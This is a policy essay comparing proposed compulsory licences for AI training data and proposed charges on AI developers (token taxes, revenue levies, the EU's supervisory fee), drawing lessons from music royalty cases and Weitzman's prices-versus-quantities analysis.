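In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee recommended that AI developers license and pay for copyrighted works in their training data, and that the government consult creators on a payment mechanism. The government ruled out a text and data mining exception to copyright in October 2025. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further by saying that artists should control both the use of their work and its price.

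But by November his government was considering a compulsory license, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas, according to a letter to Albanese from the Digital Creators Coalition (2026). Extended collective licensing lets a society that represents many copyright owners also license the works of nonmembers, who can usually opt out. The government had not published draft legislation, so it had not settled who would set a price or what the price would be based on.

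The Digital Creators Coalition, whose members represent creators and businesses in film, music, publishing and other industries, opposes all three options. It argues that they would breach Australia's treaty obligations, pay creators a tiny fraction of what their work is worth, and end the market for voluntary licenses. The last claim is too strong if the parties could still make their own deals, although the official price would then limit what creators could charge.

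The US Copyright Office, in a May 2025 report on AI training, opposed introducing a compulsory license at that time. Voluntary licensing was growing, and few of the people and companies the Office consulted wanted Congress to intervene. The Office warned that fixed rates and terms can become embedded in an industry and hard to remove, and that adopting them early might discourage better private arrangements. A license could also take years to design.

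The Office suggested extended collective licensing for cases where the market fails. The Indian committee's *One Nation One License One Payment* calls this a recommendation, but the Office had made it conditional on evidence that private licensing could not fill a particular gap.

| Proposal | Who sets the price | Royalty base | Period | Who receives the money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
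| Indian committee | Government-appointed committee | Worldwide gross revenue from the AI system | Review every three years | Owners who register their works | Recommendation; second paper overdue in October |
| Peukert | Independent authority | AI firms' revenue | Periodic review | Creators, to support new works | Study only; Parliament rejected a flat-rate license |
| Mistral | Not specified | AI providers' revenue | Not specified | Cultural projects, through an EU fund | Company's proposal |
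| Open Future | Not specified in the announcement | EU revenue from access to models | Not specified in the announcement | Creators, other owners, libraries, museums and public media | Discussion paper |
| Australian government | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Considering three options |
| U.S. Copyright Office | Owners and developers, by contract | As they agree | As they agree | Owners who sign contracts | Opposed a compulsory license in 2025 |

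### Consent, free use and the purpose of paying

Many creators object to a compulsory license at any price. Every content-industry representative the Indian committee consulted wanted voluntary licensing, and more than 50,000 people signed an international statement against unlicensed training. Some owners want to refuse altogether, perhaps because they do not want to help build a competing product. Others think they could negotiate a higher price than a regulator would set. They cite the contracts that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed with news publishers as proof that a market can work. But those contracts mostly involve large companies on both sides, as Open Future points out, and they show little about how a developer could bargain with millions of individual writers and photographers.

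Technology companies generally want to train on copyrighted works for free. They argue that a model analyzes works to learn patterns and does not publish them, so training does not use what copyright protects. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the Indian government that models trained only on licensed or public-domain material could be less effective and more biased. This is a good reason to give developers wide access, but it does not show that access should be free, because a compulsory license would also provide wide access.

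Economists disagree about whether training royalties would benefit anyone except the recipients. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank funded by governments and companies, argues that the royalties would be a windfall, because creators produced their existing works to sell to readers and listeners and would have done so without any income from AI. On this view, royalties would move money from developers to copyright owners without giving the public anything more.

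In a study commissioned by the record industry's international federation, Jorge Padilla and Kadambari Prasad reply that AI-generated music can take income from the musicians whose work trained the model. Musicians who expect to earn less will invest less in new work, which AI developers also need. Peukert accepts Martens's argument for existing works but is closer to Padilla and Prasad on future ones.

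There is some evidence that generative AI has reduced creative work, but it covers only a few markets. The Indian committee cites research on online freelancing platforms, where writing jobs fell by 30 percent after ChatGPT appeared. Peukert reviews four studies of stock-image sites that found similar reductions in human-made images, of about 20 percent in three cases. In one study, the reduction followed a decision to let people upload AI-generated images, so competition from those images may have mattered more than unpaid training.

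That difference affects what a royalty can achieve. Payment might persuade some photographers to return if they stopped uploading because they resent unpaid training. But if they stopped because customers can get a similar picture from an AI system for almost nothing, a training royalty would help only if it were large enough to replace lost sales or make AI images noticeably more expensive, and a 1 percent levy would do neither.

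## What the licensing record implies for charges on AI developers

Governments may set other prices for AI developers besides training royalties. American politicians and executives have proposed charges on the use of AI and on the electricity it consumes, mostly to replace lost taxes or support displaced workers. The European Union already makes the largest online services pay for their supervision, and ChatGPT became one of those services in August 2026. Whoever sets these charges must choose a rate, a base and a review date, as the copyright tribunals did.

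### Charges proposed in 2025 and 2026

Much of the interest in taxing AI comes from the fear that it will replace workers who pay taxes. The US government will collect an estimated $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, partly to protect that tax base.

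AI companies often sell access to their models by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial providers, Digital Today reported. He would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wants a 10 percent surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, with the money reserved for displaced workers, according to The AI Daily Brief. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use. He said it was not in his economic interest but called it a "reasonable solution to the problem," Fortune (2026) reported.

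Other proposals would charge for the equipment and energy behind AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, a draft that Senator Ron Wyden's staff published in August 2026 would instead end tax breaks for data centers, including one that lets owners deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax on the computing power used for training would have a shrinking base, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less.

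Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares. The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans* reports that the tax would give the federal government equity equal to 50 percent of the ownership of companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts. Congress would not need to keep revising the rate, because the value of the shares would rise and fall with the value of the company. But a company whose receipts rose just past $200 million would go from owing nothing to giving up a very large stake.

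Developers could also pay into an insurance pool for accidents. American nuclear law requires every reactor operator to contribute to such a pool if damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance. The hard part for AI would be dividing the cost. Suppose two developers have equal revenue, but one is expected to cause $90 million of harm a year and the other $10 million. If contributions depend on revenue, each pays $50 million. The careful developer subsidizes the careless one, and neither saves much by becoming safer. Contributions based on risk would avoid this, but an insurer would have to estimate the likelihood of accidents that have never happened.

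### Europe's supervisory fee

The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission charges these companies for enforcing the rules, dividing its estimated costs for the coming year in proportion to each service's users. The fee regulation, published on EUR-Lex, caps each company's charge at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income. The other companies make up any shortfall, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*.

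The total is much easier to check than a royalty, because nobody can check what royalty satellite radio would have paid in a free market. The Commission charged €58.2 million to cover its work in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *A Drop in the Bucket* (2025). It spent €42.56 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The estimate was more than a third too high, and anyone could see the error the following spring.

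Companies have mainly fought over how the Commission divides the total. Suppose three services with 300 million, 100 million and 100 million users share a cost of €10 million. Their fees are €6 million, €2 million and €2 million. If the owner of the largest service makes a loss, it pays nothing and the other two pay €5 million each, provided their profits are high enough. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that X and Amazon looked likely to avoid the fee because of losses. Meta complained that companies could have many users and still pay nothing, according to Cyprus Mail (2024).

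This cap could matter a great deal for AI. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land (2026), so it would owe a substantial share based on users alone, but it would owe nothing if it reported a loss for the previous financial year. A fast-growing developer may lose money for years, and those may be the years when it needs the most supervision. The satellite radio judges also gave a discount to companies with weak finances, but did not shift the cost to competitors.

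Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. The companies had counted their users differently, and some had kept information confidential, so the Commission used estimates from two outside data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures and asked for more information where those were incomplete.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court rejected that argument. The court reasoned that each service's fee depends on its number of users relative to the others, so the Commission had good reason to measure them all the same way. If every estimate were 10 percent too high, no fee would change. But the court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had put its counting method in an annex to each one. The method belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU rule that requires the Commission to consult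 national experts and lets the European Parliament and member governments object.

The D.C. Circuit also set aside the American streaming rates in 2020, partly because of how the judges adopted them. The European court, by contrast, left the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

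The Commission had already promised to propose a change to the fee rule by the end of June 2025 (Newman, *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change*, 2025). But the lawsuits continued, and documents published in March 2026 showed that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the pornography site Stripchat were contesting the fees (MLex, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*, 2026). They objected to the user counts and to the use of a whole corporate group's profits. So even a fee that covers a modest, published budget can lead to years of litigation if the regulator has not settled how to calculate it.

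### Testing a fixed charge per use

Cuban's token tax would be a fixed charge like the old two-cent royalty. If Congress set it at 50 cents per million tokens and a model's price was $10 per million, the charge would start at 5 percent of the price.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test falls about 13-fold a year. If the price of tokens fell that fast, a million would cost 77 cents after one year, and the charge would be

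$0.50 ÷ $0.77 = 65%

of the price. After two years a million tokens would cost about 6 cents, and the charge would be 845 percent.

The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when a model first reaches it, and that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed charge would soon be expensive relative to the falling cost.

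| Annual fall in price | Charge at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 5% | 16% | 52% |
| 4.7-fold | 5% | 24% | 110% |
| 13-fold | 5% | 65% | 845% |

These figures assume that a task keeps using the same number of tokens. Suppose a task uses 100,000 tokens, so it costs $1 and carries a charge of 5 cents. If each token becomes 13 times cheaper, the task costs 7.7 cents and the charge is still 5 cents. If instead a better model does the task with one-thirteenth of the tokens, the charge also falls by a factor of 13 and remains 5 percent of the price. Both changes can happen at once. Customers may also switch to newer, more expensive models, so the average price they pay could fall more slowly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the estimate does not measure average prices.

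Inflation eroded the two-cent royalty, but a fixed charge per token would probably grow as a share of the product's price because AI prices are falling. Indexing the charge to consumer prices, as the judges now do with the mechanical royalty, would make that share grow slightly faster. Weinberg's 10 percent surcharge avoids the problem because it falls with the price.

A token is also an awkward unit to tax, because each developer decides how its model divides text. A developer that divided the same document into 800 tokens instead of 1,000 would cut its tax by a fifth, even if people used the model just as much.

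### Testing a percentage of revenue

*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, October 2026) gave the company's annualized revenue as $50 billion. The earlier figure of $70 billion counted some sales through partners in full. At Amodei's 3 percent, a tax on all revenue would be $1.5 billion using the lower figure and $2.1 billion using the higher one, even though OpenAI's sales would be the same.

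Under a 3% charge on revenue, developers can owe different amounts on the same sale through a cloud company. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a developer that records the full sale owes $3, and one that records only its own share owes $2.40. Anthropic counts such sales in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, under which the treatment depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

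Anthropic's revenue would be only 6 to 10 percent lower by the other method, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). On annualized revenue of $65 billion, that would reduce a 3 percent charge by about $117 million to $195 million. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by basing the charge on what the final customer pays. They would also need to name one company to report each sale, because otherwise the developer and the cloud company might both pay on the same sale. The charge should use actual sales, because an annualized figure projects recent sales over a whole year.

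A percentage charge on AI revenue is harder to apply when a company sells AI in a bundle with other products. Suppose a company sells office software for $20, an AI assistant for $20 and both together for $30. If it divides the bundle's revenue in proportion to the separate prices, as streaming services do, $15 counts as AI revenue and a 3 percent charge is 45 cents. If the company cuts the assistant's separate price to $10 and keeps the bundle at $30, $10 counts as AI revenue and the charge falls to 30 cents. The company might do this even if very few people bought the assistant separately. Spotify reduced the amount it counted as music revenue in a similar way when it added audiobooks.

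A revenue charge also misses use that nobody pays for directly. A free chatbot brings in no subscription revenue, though lawmakers could count its advertising income. A developer that uses its own model to write software or design drugs earns no revenue from that use until it sells what it makes. The EU's supervisory fee counts users of free services, but it counts someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who uses the service all day.

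Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and let anyone run it. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less. Nobody collects revenue when a person runs one at home. Cuban would exempt this use. The 1992 recorder levy had a similar gap, which let people copy music on computers without paying the levy. A 3 percent charge would add 60 cents to a $20 subscription and probably persuade few people to switch to running a model at home. A fixed charge that had grown to 845 percent would give them a much stronger reason to switch.

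### Design rules from the licensing cases

Developers should report the figures that determine a charge before the regulator sets it. In the 1997 satellite case, the carriers withheld some of the best evidence on price. A regulator of AI could require each developer to report its users, its sales before and after partners take their share, and the separate prices of anything it bundles. If a developer didn't report on time, the regulator could use an outside estimate. The rules for making that estimate should be public before anyone receives a bill, since the Commission lost in court for failing to do this.

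Regular reviews may be too slow for AI. The two-cent royalty lasted 69 years partly because no rule required Congress to reconsider it. A law could trigger a review when a charge doubles as a share of the customer's price. But with prices falling 13-fold a year, a fixed charge per token would double its share in about three months, and each review would be out of date before it ended. For such a charge, an automatic formula based on current AI prices would work better than repeated hearings. A review makes more sense for changes that a formula cannot handle, such as a new kind of bundle.

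An interim rate should apply while a case is pending, with interest on later corrections, so that neither side has much to gain from a delay like the one over streaming rates for 2018 to 2022. A limit on backdating would help small companies avoid what happened to webcasters in 2002, when they suddenly owed four years of royalties. But the limit should not apply to a company that caused the delay by withholding information.

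The scope of a charge should depend on what a product does, and the regulator should be able to add new products after public notice. Only Congress could add computers to the 1992 recorder levy, but the European Commission had more discretion under the Digital Services Act. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. A developer that sells a model only to other businesses would probably still fall outside the Act, however capable the model was.

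Charges should rise gradually once a company outgrows a small-company exemption. If a 3 percent charge applied only to revenue above $200 million, a company earning $201 million would owe $30,000. If it applied to all revenue once a company passed $200 million, the same company would owe about $6 million. In 2007, SoundExchange's $1.25 million revenue limit for small webcasters gave them good reason to avoid growing.

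Private agreements can replace an official royalty when they protect everyone with a claim to the money. But direct deals like Clear Channel's with Big Machine can leave performers without their guaranteed share. A law on AI royalties could let companies negotiate while preserving creators' minimum shares. It could also require the parties to give the regulator their contracts, since those contracts may be the best evidence for setting the next rate.

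Two companies should not be able to leave an insurance pool by agreement, because the people they might harm would have no say. A developer could instead be exempt if it bought private insurance that protected victims at least as well. Developers could then look for a cheaper insurer without reducing what victims could recover.

### Where music is a poor guide

A compulsory copyright royalty compensates an owner for losing the right to refuse permission. The benchmarks that copyright judges use to set that royalty are of little help in setting a charge for harm. People do not sell developers the right to expose them to a cyberattack, so a regulator has no contracts to take a price from and must estimate the damage and its probability instead.

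Victor defends low music royalties because they widen access. A low charge for harm also widens access to a product, but it does so by leaving other people to bear part of the product's cost. If a developer cannot afford the damage that its product causes, that is a reason to change or withdraw the product rather than to grant a discount like satellite radio's.

A per-use charge that rises as a share of the price may be correct if it covers damage caused by each use. If each use of a model causes 1 cent of damage, the charge should remain 1 cent when the price of using the model falls from 10 cents to 1 cent. The charge would rise from 10 percent to 100 percent of the price because the damage had become a larger part of the total cost. But damage rarely depends on the number of tokens alone, since a million tokens of translation may do no harm, while a few hundred tokens of other output could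 help someone break into a hospital's computers.

Lawmakers also need to decide whether a charge on AI is meant to raise money or reduce AI use. The Tax Policy Center points out that a tax that sharply reduces use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Copyright royalties usually avoid this conflict because copyright owners and those who pay them both want people to listen to more music.

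Fewer companies would pay than the thousands of businesses that use music licenses, and they would be easier to identify. The EU's strictest rules covered 28 services after ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox came under them in August 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A regulator can audit a few companies more thoroughly, but each has more influence. If one of three large developers leaves or makes no profit, the other two may have to cover much of the budget.

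Developers can also move some of their work abroad. A tax on training computers gives them a reason to build data centers in another country, while a tax on local sales, like Mistral's proposed levy, applies wherever they train their models. But moving is expensive and depends on access to chips and electricity, so a small charge would not necessarily make anyone move.

Finally, AI training has no unit as easy to count as a play on a streaming service. A play uses one identifiable song, but, as the Indian committee noted, nobody can reliably trace what a model learned from each work. A data center can record how long its chips run, but deciding which computing should count toward a model is harder, especially when developers discard failed experiments or use one model to produce training data for another. Even an accurate total of the computing used would be a poor measure of danger, because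 a more efficient method can produce the same ability with less computing power.

### When a limit works better than a price

Economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways of controlling an activity when a regulator is unsure what it will cost companies to change. If the regulator sets a price, companies decide how much to do, so a wrong guess about their costs leads to more or less of the activity than the regulator intended. If it sets a quantity, companies must meet it whatever the cost, which may be higher or lower than the regulator expected.

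Suppose a regulator wants developers to reduce a harmful use of AI. It expects the first unit of reduction to cost them $1, the second $2, and so on. It can either charge $50 for each unit of harmful use that remains or require a reduction of 50 units. If its cost estimate is right, developers cut 50 units either way.

If every unit costs $10 more to remove than the regulator expected, developers stop at 40 units under the charge, because removing more would cost over $50 each, but still remove 50 under the requirement. Which result is better depends on how the harm changes as more units are removed.

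| How much harm each reduction prevents | Best reduction | Loss from the $50 charge | Loss from requiring 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $50 a unit | 40 units | $0 | $50 |
| $50 for the 50th unit, and $4 more for each unit before it | 48 units | $160 | $10 |

In the first row, each unit adds the same harm, and the charge works perfectly because developers remove a unit only if doing so costs less than the harm it prevents. In the second row, harm grows quickly as developers remove fewer units, so stopping at 40 is a serious mistake, while removing two too many costs little.

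Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of a price:

σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here c is how fast the cost of each further unit rises, b is how fast its benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs. If the regulator is equally likely to be $10 too high or too low, σ² is 100. Since c is 1 in the example, the advantage is $50 when b is 0 and −$150 when b is 4, matching the differences in the table. A price is better than a fixed quantity when costs rise faster than benefits fall, and worse when they rise more slowly.

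A price, such as a charge on electricity from a polluting power plant, therefore suits harms that are small, frequent and roughly proportional to use. A limit or safety standard suits harms that become much worse past some point. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a fee would let a rich developer pay and release it anyway, while a standard could prevent the release until the developer fixed the problem.

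Limits can become outdated as easily as prices. A cap on training computation would permit more capable models each year as developers learned to use computing power more efficiently. A standard based on what a model can do avoids that problem, but only if the regulator has reliable tests. A price can also have a similar effect to a limit. In cable television, the cable association argued that the 3.75 percent rate kept distant stations out as effectively as the FCC's old limits had.

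The Digital Services Act charges companies a supervisory fee to fund the Commission's staff, but it regulates their conduct through rules. Paying the fee does not exempt a company from those rules. A company with €10 billion in worldwide revenue and €2 billion in profit would owe at most €1 million a year. If it broke the rules, the Commission could fine it up to 6 percent of its revenue, or €600 million, and order it to change its practices.
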